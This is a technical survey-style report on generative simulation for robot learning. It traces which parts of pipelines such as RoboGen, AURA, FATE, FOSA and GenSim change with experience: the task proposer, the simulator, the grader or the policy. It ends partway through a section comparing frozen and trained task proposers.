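# Which component improves when robots learn from self-generated tasks

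## How a robot learns from tasks it sets itself

In generative simulation, an approach to training robots that dates from 2023, generative models produce the tasks, the virtual scenes (such as a kitchen) and the rules for scoring each attempt, all of which people used to create by hand. A controller then learns by practising the tasks in a simulator. The main generative model is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, called a prompt. With a suitable prompt, the model will produce a list of household chores, a plan or working computer code.

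The policy is the part that learns the physical skill. It is a neural network that maps what the robot observes (joint angles, the position of a door, a camera image) to an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. Training changes the policy's behaviour by adjusting numbers called weights. The simulator computes what happens after each action. It is usually a physics engine, a hand-written program of rules for motion and contact, though some groups now train a neural network, called a world model, to predict the outcome.

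A reward is a number that rates what has just happened. For example, it might be higher when the gripper gets nearer to the door handle. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the right movement, whereas in imitation learning the policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations. According to *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, conventional robot policies learn from these two kinds of experience. This report uses "grader" to mean anything that turns an attempt into a score or a pass. The most common example is a reward function.

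### A shortage of robot data

Xian, Gervet and colleagues (2023) set out the programme in *Towards Generalist Robots*, a position paper that first appeared that May. They credit the term "generative simulation" to Chuang Gan, one of the senior researchers they consulted. They started from the observation that language and image models had improved as their builders trained them on more data, which the internet supplied almost for free. But the internet has very little data on which motor commands open a jar.

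Collecting demonstrations on real robots is slow. The position paper's example is RT-1, a robot policy from 2022. Its builders spent 17 months gathering demonstrations with 13 robots. The resulting model could do basic pick-and-place, but reliable performance in new surroundings was still an open problem. Videos of people doing chores are far more plentiful, but it is hard to translate the movements of a human hand into those of a gripper. Xian and colleagues add that a demonstration mostly records a path through space. Wiping a table or opening a can of soda requires fast correction from sight and touch, and a policy that only copies the path has trouble recovering once it drifts away.

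Simulation avoids most of this. A simulated robot can fail any number of times without breaking anything, and many copies can practise in parallel. By 2023, policies trained in simulation could already control physical robots that walked on humanoid legs or played soccer, but each policy did one short, narrow task. Xian and colleagues say this is because reinforcement learning works for short skills but not yet for long sequences of them, and because nobody had a way to scale up the variety of tasks and scenes. Someone had to build each one, and this work is still needed. *SR-Platform* (2026) lists what a robotics engineer does to set up a single scene without tools that automate it: find or model the 3D objects, convert their file formats, write the scene description, place everything so that nothing collides, and add the robot in a sensible starting position.

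A language model can learn from text that a microwave has a door and that soup comes in a bowl, but it had been trained on almost no data about forces, contacts and joint torques. The proposal was therefore to have the language model write the tasks, scenes and rewards, and to have the robot learn physical skills by practising in the simulator.

The premise that a language model knows nothing about movement is weaker than it was. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, can steer a robot arm directly from images without task-specific training. It succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average across the 42 simulated tasks of a benchmark called RoboDojo, while the best of the trained robot policies they list reached 19.34%. Both numbers are low, and the survey notes that running such a model as a controller is slow and expensive. So practising a policy in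 simulation still has a place, but the model's supposed ignorance of movement is no longer a good reason for it.

The position paper sketched a pipeline and included some sample answers from GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time, but reported no trained robot. Katara, Xian and Fragkiadaki (2023) built the first working version the same year, in *Gen2Sim*. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) then built a broader one, *RoboGen*, which also covers legged robots and soft materials such as dough. *RoboGen* publishes its prompts nearly in full, so it is a good case to follow from start to finish.

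### One cycle, with a microwave

A RoboGen cycle for a robot arm begins with an ordinary program that draws an object at random from a fixed list that the developers chose. Suppose it draws a microwave. The microwave comes from a dataset of objects with moving parts, and its file records two relevant joints, the hinge of the door and the pivot of the timer knob.

To propose a task, the program sends GPT-4 a prompt containing the word "microwave", a list of the microwave's joints, a label for each part, and one worked example about an oven. The instructions limit the reply to household tasks and exclude a few kinds, such as cleaning the object or taking it apart. In the example that Wang and colleagues give, the reply contains a task named "heat up a bowl of soup", a description (put the bowl in the microwave, close the door, set the timer), one extra object that the task needs, and the joints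 the robot will have to move. The developers run GPT-4 at a high temperature for this step to make its answers more varied, and at a lower temperature for all later steps. The result is text, and GPT-4 itself does not change.

To build the scene, GPT-4 answers a further series of prompts, and its answers fill in a file that the simulator can load. A search program looks for a bowl of soup in Objaverse, a collection of more than 800,000 3D objects, and returns the ten closest matches. Gemini-Pro, a Google model that handles images as well as text, writes a caption for each match, and GPT-4 compares the caption with the task so that the program can drop unsuitable objects. GPT-4 also supplies sizes, positions and the starting angle of each joint, because a door that the robot must learn to open has to start closed. One prompt includes this same soup task as a worked example, in which the microwave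 is 0.6 metres across its longest side, the bowl is 0.15 metres, and a plate, a sponge and an oven are added as clutter. If two objects overlap, ordinary code pushes them apart. This step produces a lasting scene file but does not change the physics engine, Genesis.

*Dividing the task.* Heating soup is too long for one round of reinforcement learning, so GPT-4 splits it into sub-tasks, and this plan persists as text. RoboGen's list of generated tasks includes a similar one, "Set Soup Bowl in Microwave", which has seven sub-tasks; the average is about three. Wang and colleagues print the steps for another task of that length, throwing away trash: grasp the lid of the can, open it, grasp the trash, put it in, let go, grasp the lid again, close it. By analogy, a reconstruction of the soup task would be something like: grasp the door, open it, grasp the bowl, put it inside, let go, grasp the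 timer knob, turn it. This reconstruction fits the counts in the next step.

In RoboGen, GPT-4 chooses one of three built-in methods for each sub-task. Grasping and letting go are ready-made routines. To grasp, the program picks a random point on the object, a motion planner finds a collision-free path to it, and the gripper, a suction cup, moves forward until it touches. RoboGen uses reinforcement learning for actions that involve continuous contact, such as opening a door or turning a knob. For dough and similar materials, it uses trajectory optimisation, which adjusts a single motion directly until it gives the right result. In the soup-bowl task, four of the seven sub-tasks used ready-made routines, which involve no policy training, and three used reinforcement learning.

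*Writing the reward.* For each of the three reinforcement-learning sub-tasks GPT-4 writes a short function in the programming language Python. The one it returned for the lid of the trash can is typical, and a microwave door would need the same thing:

$$R = -\lVert x_{\text{gripper}} - x_{\text{door}} \rVert \; - \; 5\,\lvert q - q_{\text{open}} \rvert$$

Here $x$ is a position, $q$ is the hinge's current angle and $q_{\text{open}}$ is its angle when fully open. The first term penalizes the policy for the distance between the gripper and the door. The second penalizes it for how far the door still has to open, and has five times the weight. A separate line marks the sub-task as done when the hinge is within a tenth of its range from fully open. For a microwave door, Katara and colleagues use an even shorter rule, which subtracts the distance between the gripper and the handle from how far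 the door is open.

How much of this is GPT-4's own design is debatable. The prompt contains a worked example for a refrigerator door, and the code for the trash can matches it almost line by line, including the factor of five and the tolerance of a tenth. The function is saved as a file, and training does not change it.

RoboGen then trains a policy for the sub-task, using a small network with three layers of 256 units. The network receives the exact positions of the robot and the objects, which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. It returns six numbers, three for moving the gripper and three for turning it. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains the network for a million simulator steps. RoboGen runs this procedure eight times for each sub-task, picks the run that ended with the highest reward, and starts the next sub-task from where that run left the scene.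 A sub-task learned this way usually takes two to three hours on eight processor threads.

The process ends with trained networks for the door, the bowl and the knob, and recordings of the robot's motion. The program then picks another object at random, perhaps a laptop, and starts again. The next prompt includes nothing about how the robot did with the microwave. Wang and colleagues suggest sending simulator results back to the model that writes the rewards, but leave that to future work.

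### The loop in symbols

Let $\phi$ stand for the weights of the task proposer, $\psi$ for the parameters of the simulator, $r$ for the grader and $\theta$ for the weights of the policy. With $c$ for the prompt and $\tau$ for a task together with its scene, one cycle is

$$\tau \sim P_\phi(\,\cdot \mid c\,), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f_\psi(s_t, a_t).$$

The proposer $P_\phi$ produces a task from the prompt. At each moment $t$ the policy $\pi_\theta$ looks at the state $s_t$ and produces an action $a_t$, and the simulator $f_\psi$ computes the next state. The grader for this task, $r_\tau$, scores each step, and training looks for weights that make the expected total large:

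$$\theta' \approx \arg\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} r_\tau(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

(Soft actor-critic is more elaborate. It adds a bonus for varied actions and trains further networks that estimate future reward. Their weights change too, but they serve only the training and do not move the robot.)

The maximization is over $\theta$ alone. Both $\phi$ and $\psi$ help determine the task and the outcome of every action, but no equation updates them, so a full cycle takes $(\phi, \psi, \theta)$ to $(\phi, \psi, \theta')$. The grader carries the subscript $\tau$ because GPT-4 writes a new reward function for each sub-task. But the next reward function does not depend on how well the last one worked, so there is no reason to expect the hundredth to be better than the first.

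A single $\theta$ also makes RoboGen look more unified than it is. Each reinforcement-learning sub-task has its own network, so practice on the microwave door does not improve the robot's handling of the timer knob or the laptop. Xian and colleagues wanted to use the many small policies as training data for one general policy, and Katara and colleagues left that step for later.

In *SimFoundry* (2026), a model that reads images proposed 13 tasks for a simulated copy of a cluttered real scene. People steered the robot through each task ten times, software expanded those recordings to 100 per task, and a single existing policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, was trained further on the whole set. The robot therefore learns by imitating people rather than by practising alone. As in RoboGen, the model that proposes tasks works from a prompt, and the training goes into the policy.

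### Fixed, transient and learned parts

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) divides the elements of a learning agent into three kinds. Learning does not affect fixed elements, such as code the agent cannot modify. Transient elements, such as the momentary activity inside a network, do not carry over from one episode to the next. Learned elements change in response to a feedback signal, and their changes lead to differences in performance. Schaul applies these categories to the inside of an agent, but they also work for the whole loop if weights and text get separate columns. The table applies them this way to the microwave cycle.

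| Component | Receives | Outputs | Do its weights or parameters change? | Does its prompt, file or code change? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task proposer, $\phi$ (GPT-4) | An object, its parts, one worked example | A task, the extra objects it needs, the joints to move | No (fixed) | Yes, a new object in each prompt (transient) | OpenAI trains the weights; RoboGen's developers edit the prompt or swap the model |
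| Simulator, $\psi$ (Genesis) | A scene file, then one action at a time | The next state | No (fixed) | Yes, a new scene file for each task | Genesis's developers write the engine; GPT-4 and the search program fill in the scene |
| Grader, $r$ | The state of the scene | A reward and a pass or fail | It has no weights | Yes, new code for each sub-task, with no revision after training | GPT-4 writes the code, on the model of the developers' examples |
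| Training algorithm (soft actor-critic) | Attempts and their rewards | Adjustments to $\theta$ | Its settings stay fixed | No | RoboGen's developers |
| Policy, $\theta$ | Positions of robot and objects | A movement of the gripper | Yes (learned) | It takes no prompt | The training algorithm |

The grader is hard to classify in this scheme. Its code doesn't change during a million steps of practice, so it is fixed while the policy trains. Different code replaces it when the next sub-task begins, so it is transient if a whole cycle counts as one episode.

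Weights and text need separate columns because either can change what a language model does. Suppose the developers added code that wrote "the robot failed to open the microwave" in a notebook and included the notebook in every later prompt. GPT-4 might then propose easier doors, even with its weights $\phi$ unchanged. The notebook would count as learned, since Schaul's category includes knowledge as well as weights. The basic loop has no notebook, so its prompt changes between cycles only because the random draw changes.

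The proposer can also be upgraded by replacing it. Wang and colleagues designed RoboGen so that a newer model can take GPT-4's place, and they present this as a way for the system to keep improving. It probably is, but the gain would come from OpenAI's training run and wouldn't depend on anything the robot did.

Whether such a gain counts as the robot's own depends on which components count as part of the robot. Schaul uses "agent" only for what an outside observer can evaluate unambiguously, and treats the rest as the system around it. Wang and colleagues call their entire pipeline a robotic agent, including the part that proposes tasks, so in their usage a better proposer makes a better agent. If the agent is only the policy, a better proposer improves its training, but the policy must still be tested to show what it has learned. A robot that fails to heat the soup in March and manages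 it in June may have better policy weights, a newer language model, a more accurate simulator, a more lenient grader or more stored notes, and a success rate alone does not show which of these changed.

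## The language model that proposes the tasks

In RoboGen, Wang and colleagues use a frozen GPT-4 to propose tasks because it has knowledge of what objects are for and which tasks are worth learning. If the task is to fetch a document from a safe, GPT-4 has to specify that the document starts inside the safe. If the task is to put a book into a drawer, it has to make the drawer bigger than the book. A programmer could write rules for these two cases, but hardly for every object in a house.

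People still supply the pool of objects, the part labels, the prompts and a fixed list of 11 seed tasks. For legged robots and soft materials, the program samples a few seed tasks instead of an object, puts them in the prompt as examples and asks GPT-4 for new ones. Wang and colleagues treat the seeds as hints, so GPT-4 can propose something quite different. A later section considers whether such starting points limit what the robot can ever practise.

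### How varied the tasks are

Wang and colleagues measured the variety of 106 generated tasks, mainly with Self-BLEU, a score based on how many short runs of words each task description shares with the others in its set. A lower score means less repetition. RoboGen scored 0.284, and four hand-built benchmarks scored 0.299 (Behavior-100), 0.317 (RLBench), 0.322 (Meta-World) and 0.674 (ManiSkill2). RoboGen's lead over Behavior-100 is small. Its lead is wider for pictures of the starting scenes, where the average similarity was 0.193 for RoboGen and 0.332 for the most varied benchmark, but much of that lead probably comes from the huge library of 3D objects rather than from GPT-4.

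They also inspected 155 generated tasks by hand and found 13, about 8%, with a faulty scene. Some tasks needed a function that the 3D model lacked, such as loading paper into a printer whose tray does not move. In others, GPT-4 misinterpreted a joint because it could not determine whether an angle of zero leaves a door open or closed. Others needed objects that fit each other exactly, such as staples for a particular stapler, and the search found no matching pair. GPT-4 has general information about printers, doors and staplers, but not about the particular file loaded in the simulator. The basic loop does not return these errors to GPT-4, so it can propose the same impossible task again.

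None of these variety scores measures what the robot does. "Open the cupboard" and "swing back the pantry door" share almost no words, but both may require the same pull on the same kind of hinge. A set of tasks could score well on Self-BLEU and still train one skill repeatedly.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, therefore measured the robot's motion as well as the wording. They compared RoboGen with GenSim, which generates table-top pick-and-place tasks, and BBSEA, whose tasks involve table-top objects and drawers. For wording they used a formula based on meaning:

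$$\text{div} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log\Big(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_i^{\top} e_j\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $e_i$ is the list of numbers a language model produces from description $i$. The product $e_i^{\top} e_j$ is large when two descriptions have similar meanings, so a higher total means more variety.

To measure how varied the motions were, they recorded 40 attempts at each task, trained a world model on 10, 20 or all 40 recordings, and measured its prediction error. The error is low from the start if the motions are much alike, because a few recordings are enough, but if they are varied it starts high and falls as the model trains on more recordings.

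| System | Wording, scored with MiniLM | Wording, scored with Llama 3.2 | Prediction error, 10 recordings | Prediction error, 40 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim | 0.75 | 0.34 | 68.3 to 245.0 | 14.5 to 29.6 |
| RoboGen | 0.84 | 0.28 | 16.2 to 45.8 | 6.4 to 14.5 |
| BBSEA | 1.28 | 0.29 | 402.4 to 561.6 | 69.6 to 87.9 |

(The ranges cover the groups into which Chen and colleagues sorted each system's tasks.)

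The wording scores depend heavily on which language model does the scoring. GenSim comes last with MiniLM and first with Llama 3.2, and Chen and colleagues conclude that text is an unreliable guide to variety. On motion, RoboGen is clearly the least varied of the three, despite its range of objects. The raw errors are only roughly comparable because the three systems record different scenes, but a simple explanation for RoboGen's low errors is that all the recordings of a given task begin from the same starting state. A better task proposer wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in how the pipeline collects its data. The fault also affects learning. When Chen and colleagues trained policies to imitate RoboGen's recordings and then varied the scene, the colours and the robot's starting position, the success rate was zero.

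Vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) also rated the quality of individual tasks. One rating assessed whether a picture of the scene fit the task description, and the other whether eight frames from a video showed the task completed. In one case, the robot had to move a stick into a green bin but left it on top. The scene got 4.00 out of 5 and the attempt 2.40 out of 10.

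RoboGen's tasks scored high for completion but notably low for scenes, because objects often collided when loaded, leaving clutter that was hard to recognise. The low scene score is hard to reconcile with the same study's introduction, which ranks RoboGen's tasks highest for quality. GenSim scored best for scenes but poorly for completion. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the poor completion score to the rating model, which had trouble with GenSim's overhead views. A low score can therefore result from a flawed task or from the rating model's errors.

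Chen and colleagues compared the tasks that each team had published with new ones generated by running that team's released code. They expected the new tasks to be worse because the teams had filtered the published ones before release, and some scores did fall. But completion improved for RoboGen and BBSEA, and scene quality improved for GenSim. Chen and colleagues credit the newer foundation models, so these gains seem to come from replacing the proposer, not from any robot's practice.

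### Writing the robot's results into the prompt

In several systems, a program keeps a record of the policy's results and adds them to later prompts, as with the notebook in the microwave example. One way to find out where this learning is stored is to ask what the system would lose if someone deleted that record.

CurricuLLM, which Ryu and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a fairly short feedback path. It builds a curriculum, a series of training tasks that leads up to a difficult one. According to *Adaptive Aerial Loco-Manipulation Policy Learning via LLM-Assisted Proactive Task Generation* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the code for the tasks, a training algorithm produces policies from them, and the system evaluates those policies. The language model then receives information about the robot's progress on the curriculum so far. Without this feedback, the policy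 would keep its skills, but the model would have to write the next task without knowing what the robot could already do.

Zhu, Tanaka and Hong (2025) object in *AURA* that most pipelines of this kind treat each training run as independent and so repeat old mistakes. Their system, AURA, keeps a database of past runs. A person sets the goal, such as getting a small humanoid to walk outdoors and withstand pushes, and the language model (GPT-4.1) designs the training stages that lead to it. AURA therefore proposes intermediate tasks but does not choose the final one.

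At the start of a run, one copy of the model turns the user's request and a description of the robot into a search query, and the database returns files from similar past runs. A second copy selects the most relevant files, and a third reads them and writes a plan with several stages, which might progress from flat ground to rough ground with stronger pushes. Further calls to the model produce the reward functions, training settings and random variations in physics for each stage. Ordinary code checks the format of these files before training starts. After each stage, the model reads the training results and may change the next stage. At the end, the program stores the files in the database with test scores and the user's comments.

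Zhu and colleagues tested AURA without the database. Across 100 runs, the share in which the files passed the checks and training started fell from 99% to 38%. CurricuLLM reached 31% in the same comparison, but on a different humanoid. The database clearly helps AURA produce working files, but the test didn't measure how well the robots walked.

In a second experiment, AURA started with an empty database and went through five rounds of designing a curriculum and training a walking policy. In the first round, the policy did worse than one trained with rewards designed by a human expert. Scores rose from the second round on. In the fifth, the robot scored about four times as high as the expert baseline for staying upright and about three times as high for following speed commands. In that last round, the model relied more on the files from round three than on those from round four, so it wasn't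 just copying the latest attempt. However, the experiment didn't include five comparable rounds without the database, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the database.

The database can hold facts about this robot that GPT-4.1 could not have learned from text. The humanoid is 0.6 metres tall and has very small feet, which makes a slow stepping rhythm almost impossible. Zhu and colleagues say that even a person would find this hard to infer from the file that describes the robot's body, and that past runs help the model to recognise it. Without the database, GPT-4.1 would have only its general knowledge of walking robots.

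Ru and colleagues' system, ALMA, also chooses what to practise. The robot is a drone with an arm. Its policy controls only the four rotors. Outside commands move the arm, and every arm movement pushes the drone off course. Each training task combines a flight path with an arm movement, and the language model generates the arm movement.

1. GPT-5.6 Sol reads records of the current policy's flights, along with notes from earlier rounds, and looks for arm movements during which the drone drifted.
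2. It writes a new motion program, which specifies the joints that move, their directions, and the order of movements and pauses.
3. A sampling routine fills in the sizes, durations and starting times, and the system keeps only the versions that are physically feasible.
4. The current policy flies each version without learning from it. The less time the drone spends within its permitted error, the higher the priority of that movement.
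5. The program tries small variations and gentler versions of the selected movements, tests them again and adds the survivors to training. They make up 5% of episodes at first and never more than 20%.

To test whether the model's proposals were better than random ones, Ru and colleagues trained one version with no generated tasks and another with random variations selected by the same procedure. They compared these with the version trained on the model's proposals, using arm movements faster than those in training. The average position error was 2.94 cm with no generated tasks, 2.81 cm with random variations and 2.49 cm with the model's proposals. The model's proposals also gave the best results on four of the other five measures. However, each version had only three training runs, and the gap between random and model proposals is smaller than the spread between runs (about 0.3 to 0.4 cm),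 so the evidence is encouraging but not strong.

Ru and colleagues do not report a test with the notes deleted. Deleting them would probably do less harm than in AURA, because flying the current policy again would produce new records of its weak points, and the selected arm movements and the policy's weights would remain. The system would lose the history of which difficulties the model had already tried to address.

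### Checking and repairing impossible tasks

*FATE* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the kind of error that RoboGen makes with printers and staplers. It uses feedback about the tasks themselves to try to repair faulty ones before they waste training time. Its simulated robot is an arm on a wheeled base, so a task can fail because the robot can't reach something or because the scene makes no sense.

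A vision-language model first checks the scene for objects out of reach, objects that cannot do what the task requires, implausible physics and things the robot's body can't handle. If it finds a fault, the system moves or resizes an object, or loosens the instruction, and checks again. The robot then attempts the task in simulation. If the robot fails, the model examines the attempt, and the system goes back a step and changes the motion planner, the reward or the scene. In one example, the task was to heat food in a microwave. After the first check, the system replaced a raw egg with a ready meal. The robot then failed to grasp the food, and a new motion plan fixed that. Finally, the food did not fit in the microwave, so the system shrank it.

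| Version | Scene passes | Attempt passes, given a valid scene | Feasible overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 41.5% | 30.4% | 12.6% |
| Scene check and repair only | 93.8% | 69.7% | 65.4% |
| Full loop | 97.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% |

(The last column is the product of the other two, which is why the middle one reads as a conditional rate.)

The system repaired 298 of the 333 failures it detected (89.5%), so most of the impossible proposals were only slightly wrong. Learning failures were the hardest to repair, and the system fixed 58 of 76.

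The 92.1% may overstate how well FATE works, because it comes from FATE's own checks, which count a missed fault as a success. Against human labels, the checking model caught 87% of the faults, and 90% of the faults it reported were real. Some repairs also make the task easier, such as shrinking the food until it fits. In the paper's comparison on variety, the figures for a rival called GenSim-V2 are identical to those that Wang and colleagues published for the original GenSim, including the count of 70 tasks, so they probably don't describe the newer system.

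The 12.6% for unchecked tasks isn't directly comparable with RoboGen's 8% of faulty scenes, though it looks much worse. Wang and colleagues checked scenes for errors, while Wei and colleagues also required a robot to finish the task by driving and manipulating objects.

None of this improves the language model that proposes the tasks. In the published algorithm, each task starts from a random seed and a library of objects, and the repairs apply only to that task, so the next proposal is as likely as the last to be impossible before any repairs.

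### Direct proposals against structured search

A feasible task is useless for practice if the robot can already do it or has no chance of learning it. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Generative Flow on Symbolic Abstractions for Embodiment Capability Discovery*, argue that a language model is poorly suited to judging this, since how hard a task sounds may have little to do with how hard it is for a particular body. Their simulated hand never turned a simple cube to a required orientation, but it succeeded with a ball of similar size in more than half of the tasks.

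Their system, FOSA, builds each task from symbolic pieces (a robot, a ramp, low friction, a speed to maintain) under rules that exclude invalid combinations. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, turns the result into a simulated environment and suggests which pieces might go together, but it doesn't decide which tasks to keep. That depends mainly on what the robot learns. Let $J_0$ be the success rate before training on the task and $J$ the rate afterwards. If training helps, the main part of the score simplifies to

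$$F = 4\,(1 - J)(J - J_0),$$

and otherwise it is zero. A task that the robot masters completely scores nothing, and neither does one on which it makes no progress. The maximum of 1 goes to a task that takes the robot from never succeeding to succeeding half the time. Smaller terms reward novelty and penalise long task descriptions.

Yu and Liu compared several ways of choosing tasks on four robots: a wheeled vehicle, a hand, a quadruped and a humanoid. For each method, they trained policies on 256 tasks per robot, then combined each robot's policies into one that follows written instructions. They tested these combined policies on four held-out tasks per robot, 16 in all.

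| How the system chose tasks | Mean reward on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| The language model proposes each task from the list of past ones | 0.46 |
| Tree search, with branches from the language model | 0.43 |
| Tree search over the symbolic pieces, no language model | 0.63 |
| The language model proposes edits under FOSA's rules and scoring | 0.74 |
| FOSA's trained task generator | 0.83 |

(The first two figures are averages of the individual task scores that Yu and Liu list.)

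When the language model proposed tasks directly, it did worse than a plain search that used no language model to choose tasks. In the fourth row, the same frozen model reached 0.74 using FOSA's building blocks and scores that came from the robot's learning. This closes most of the gap between 0.46 and 0.83 without a trained generator. The language model's edits did as well as FOSA or better on the vehicle and the hand, but averaged only 0.50 on the humanoid, which accounts for much of the remaining gap. Yu and Liu attribute the humanoid result to words being a poor guide to difficulty when balance and contact involve the whole body.

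The policies were also tested on a real vehicle and a real quadruped, with six trials on each of eight new tasks. FOSA's policies succeeded in 18 of 48 trials, and the policies from direct proposals succeeded in 6. Both counts are low, but the two methods ranked in the same order in simulation. Throughout the comparison, each method had one discovery run per robot, so luck may account for some of the differences. All the methods also used the same language model, which is far from the strongest available in 2026. A better model might close more of the gap, particularly if it had access to the robot's results.

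### Whether the proposer improves

None of these systems updates a language model's weights based on what the robot does. AURA comes closest to having a proposer that learns, because its database persists between runs and GPT-4.1 produces far fewer working files without it. In Schaul's terms, the database is a learned element. But AURA stores what it learns in the database, so a different frozen model could presumably use much of it. ALMA's notes may work the same way, though the comparison with random variations tested the model and its notes together.

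FOSA is different because its task generator is a neural network separate from the language model. After the robot trains on a task, the generator's weights change so that it is more likely to propose tasks the robot learned from. The generator therefore gets better at proposing tasks as the robot gains experience, while the language model stays frozen. The next section covers systems that train the language model itself.

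## When the task proposer is trained too

GenSim, one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues compared, is an early case in which generated robot tasks also changed the weights of a language model. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *GenSim*, started from ten table-top tasks that people had written, such as putting coloured blocks into bowls, and used GPT-4 to extend the set to more than 100. (This is a different team from the one that built RoboGen.)

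Each GenSim task is a short Python program that places objects on a table and lists the goals. Ordinary code checks that the program runs and that a scripted demonstrator completes the task, using target positions it can read from the program. GPT-4 then judges three times whether the task is new and matches its description. If the judgments agree that it meets both conditions, the task enters a library. Later prompts include the names of past tasks and some of their code, which helps GPT-4 avoid repeats.

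The team used this library in two ways. First, they trained a policy to imitate recordings of the scripted demonstrator. They then trained it a little further on 10 to 25 recordings of each of 12 real tasks, and tested it on a physical arm with ten trials per task. The policy succeeded in 62.5% of trials when it had first trained on 70 generated tasks in simulation, 39.2% when it had first trained on only the human-written tasks, and 27.5% when it had no training in simulation. The generated set was several times larger than the human-written one, so this is evidence that having more tasks helps, not that GPT-4 writes better ones.

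Wang, Ling and colleagues also used the library to fine-tune two language models, GPT-3.5 and the open-source Code Llama, by training them further on this small, specialised dataset to write a task's code from its name. They then tested the models on ten held-out names. Both wrote working code more often after fine-tuning. With prompting alone, Code Llama had been useless because it mostly copied the example in the prompt, but fine-tuning brought it close to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 still performed best, without any fine-tuning.

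This changes the model's weights, but only in a limited way. The fine-tuned models learned to implement a task that someone else had named, so they didn't get better at choosing what to practise. Their training data came from GPT-4's approved programs and contained nothing about which tasks were easy or hard for any robot. Wang, Ling and colleagues did train a policy on tasks written by a fine-tuned open-source model, and the policy improved about as much as with GPT-4's tasks, but they did this only once. They mention using a fine-tuned model's output to train the next one, but leave it for future work.

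### A generator that adapts without new weights

In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent named SimCoder builds 3D city scenes in the game engine Unreal Engine 5 and turns them into navigation tasks. The method section states that the weights of SimCoder's language model stay the same. Only its context changes, which includes the results of the last round and a library of tools and written instructions that SimCoder adds to as it works. The paper describes SimCoder as evolving together with the agent that practises in its scenes, which is easy to mistake for training.

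The library makes a large difference. On nine test scenes, a plain coding agent scored 0.16 out of 1 for scene quality. Ready-made tools raised this to 0.45, automatic scene checks added 0.10, and letting SimCoder write and reuse its own tools and instructions added another 0.21.

In the experiment on joint adaptation, SimCoder moved up a level of difficulty each time the agent's success rate passed a threshold. There were eight levels, each with longer paths and more obstacles than the last. The agent was also a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, and its weights stayed fixed too. It learned by adding rules to its own prompt after failures, such as to turn around first if the goal is behind it. After this practice, it succeeded in 90% of attempts on a separate navigation benchmark, compared with 72% after practice at one fixed difficulty and 50% with no practice.

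So adapting the tasks added 18 points here without any training of the proposer. This is the same kind of adaptation as AURA's, and a trained proposer has to improve on it by enough to justify the extra training. A few lines of ordinary code could decide when to raise the difficulty.

### Rewarding tasks that are sometimes solved

Language model researchers have trained the proposer by reinforcement learning. Current designs go back to two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero (Zhao, Wu and colleagues) and R-Zero (Huang, Yu and colleagues). A proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them, and both learn from the results. The solver corresponds to the robot's policy.

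In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes and solves the tasks. Its problems are about short Python programs, so running the program checks the answer. R-Zero trains two copies of a model on mathematics, where it has no program to run, so it treats the answer that most of the solver's attempts agree on as correct. The idea of a learner that sets its own curriculum is older than both systems, and *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) traces it in simulated bodies to at least 2018.

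The proposer needs a reward of its own. Rewarding it whenever the solver succeeds would produce trivial problems, and rewarding it for failures would produce impossible ones. Neither kind helps, because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely, so if every attempt gets the same score it has nothing to compare. The usual answer is to reward problems that the solver solves some of the time. If $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, a simple version is

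$$r(p) = 1 - 2\,\lvert p - 0.5 \rvert .$$

Suppose the robot's policy practised under this rule. If the policy never opens the microwave, $p = 0$ and the proposer gets a reward of $1 - 2(0.5) = 0$. If it succeeds half the time, the proposer gets $1 - 2(0) = 1$, the maximum. If it succeeds nine times in ten, the proposer gets $1 - 2(0.4) = 0.2$, so it gains little from proposing more doors like that.

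Liu and colleagues use this formula, along with small bonuses for varied actions and for splitting a task into parts. R-Zero's reward is half of it, and drops to zero outside a window of success rates. Absolute Zero instead gives a reward of $1 - p$ if the solver succeeds at least once and fails at least once. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the full reward for success rates between 0.25 and 0.75 and reduces it smoothly outside that range.

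| Success rate $p$ | $1 - 2\lvert p - 0.5\rvert$ | Absolute Zero | Tool-R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.125 (one in eight) | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.46 |

(The Tool-R0 column follows from its published settings and covers only the part of the reward that depends on difficulty.)

The three differ most in the second row. Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for problems the solver can barely solve, while the other two give it for problems of intermediate difficulty. When the solver can barely solve a problem, a handful of attempts gives a poor estimate of $p$, and it is hard to tell whether the problem is difficult or badly posed.

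In the symbols of the microwave example, the proposer's weights $\phi$ now have an update rule:

$$\phi' \approx \arg\max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\phi}\big[\,1 - 2\,\lvert p_\theta(\tau) - 0.5 \rvert\,\big],$$

where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the current policy's success rate on task $\tau$. A full cycle then takes $(\phi, \psi, \theta)$ to $(\phi', \psi, \theta')$. The policy's weights $\theta$ appear inside the proposer's reward, so as the policy improves, a task that used to earn 1 earns less and the proposer has to move on.

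### Frozen and trained proposers compared

Tool-R0 provides the most direct test of whether training the proposer helps. Its solver learns to call tools. Given a request and a list of functions (search for flights, book a hotel), it must pick the right function and fill in the details. The proposer, which Acikgoz and colleagues call the generator, writes the request, the list of functions and the correct call.

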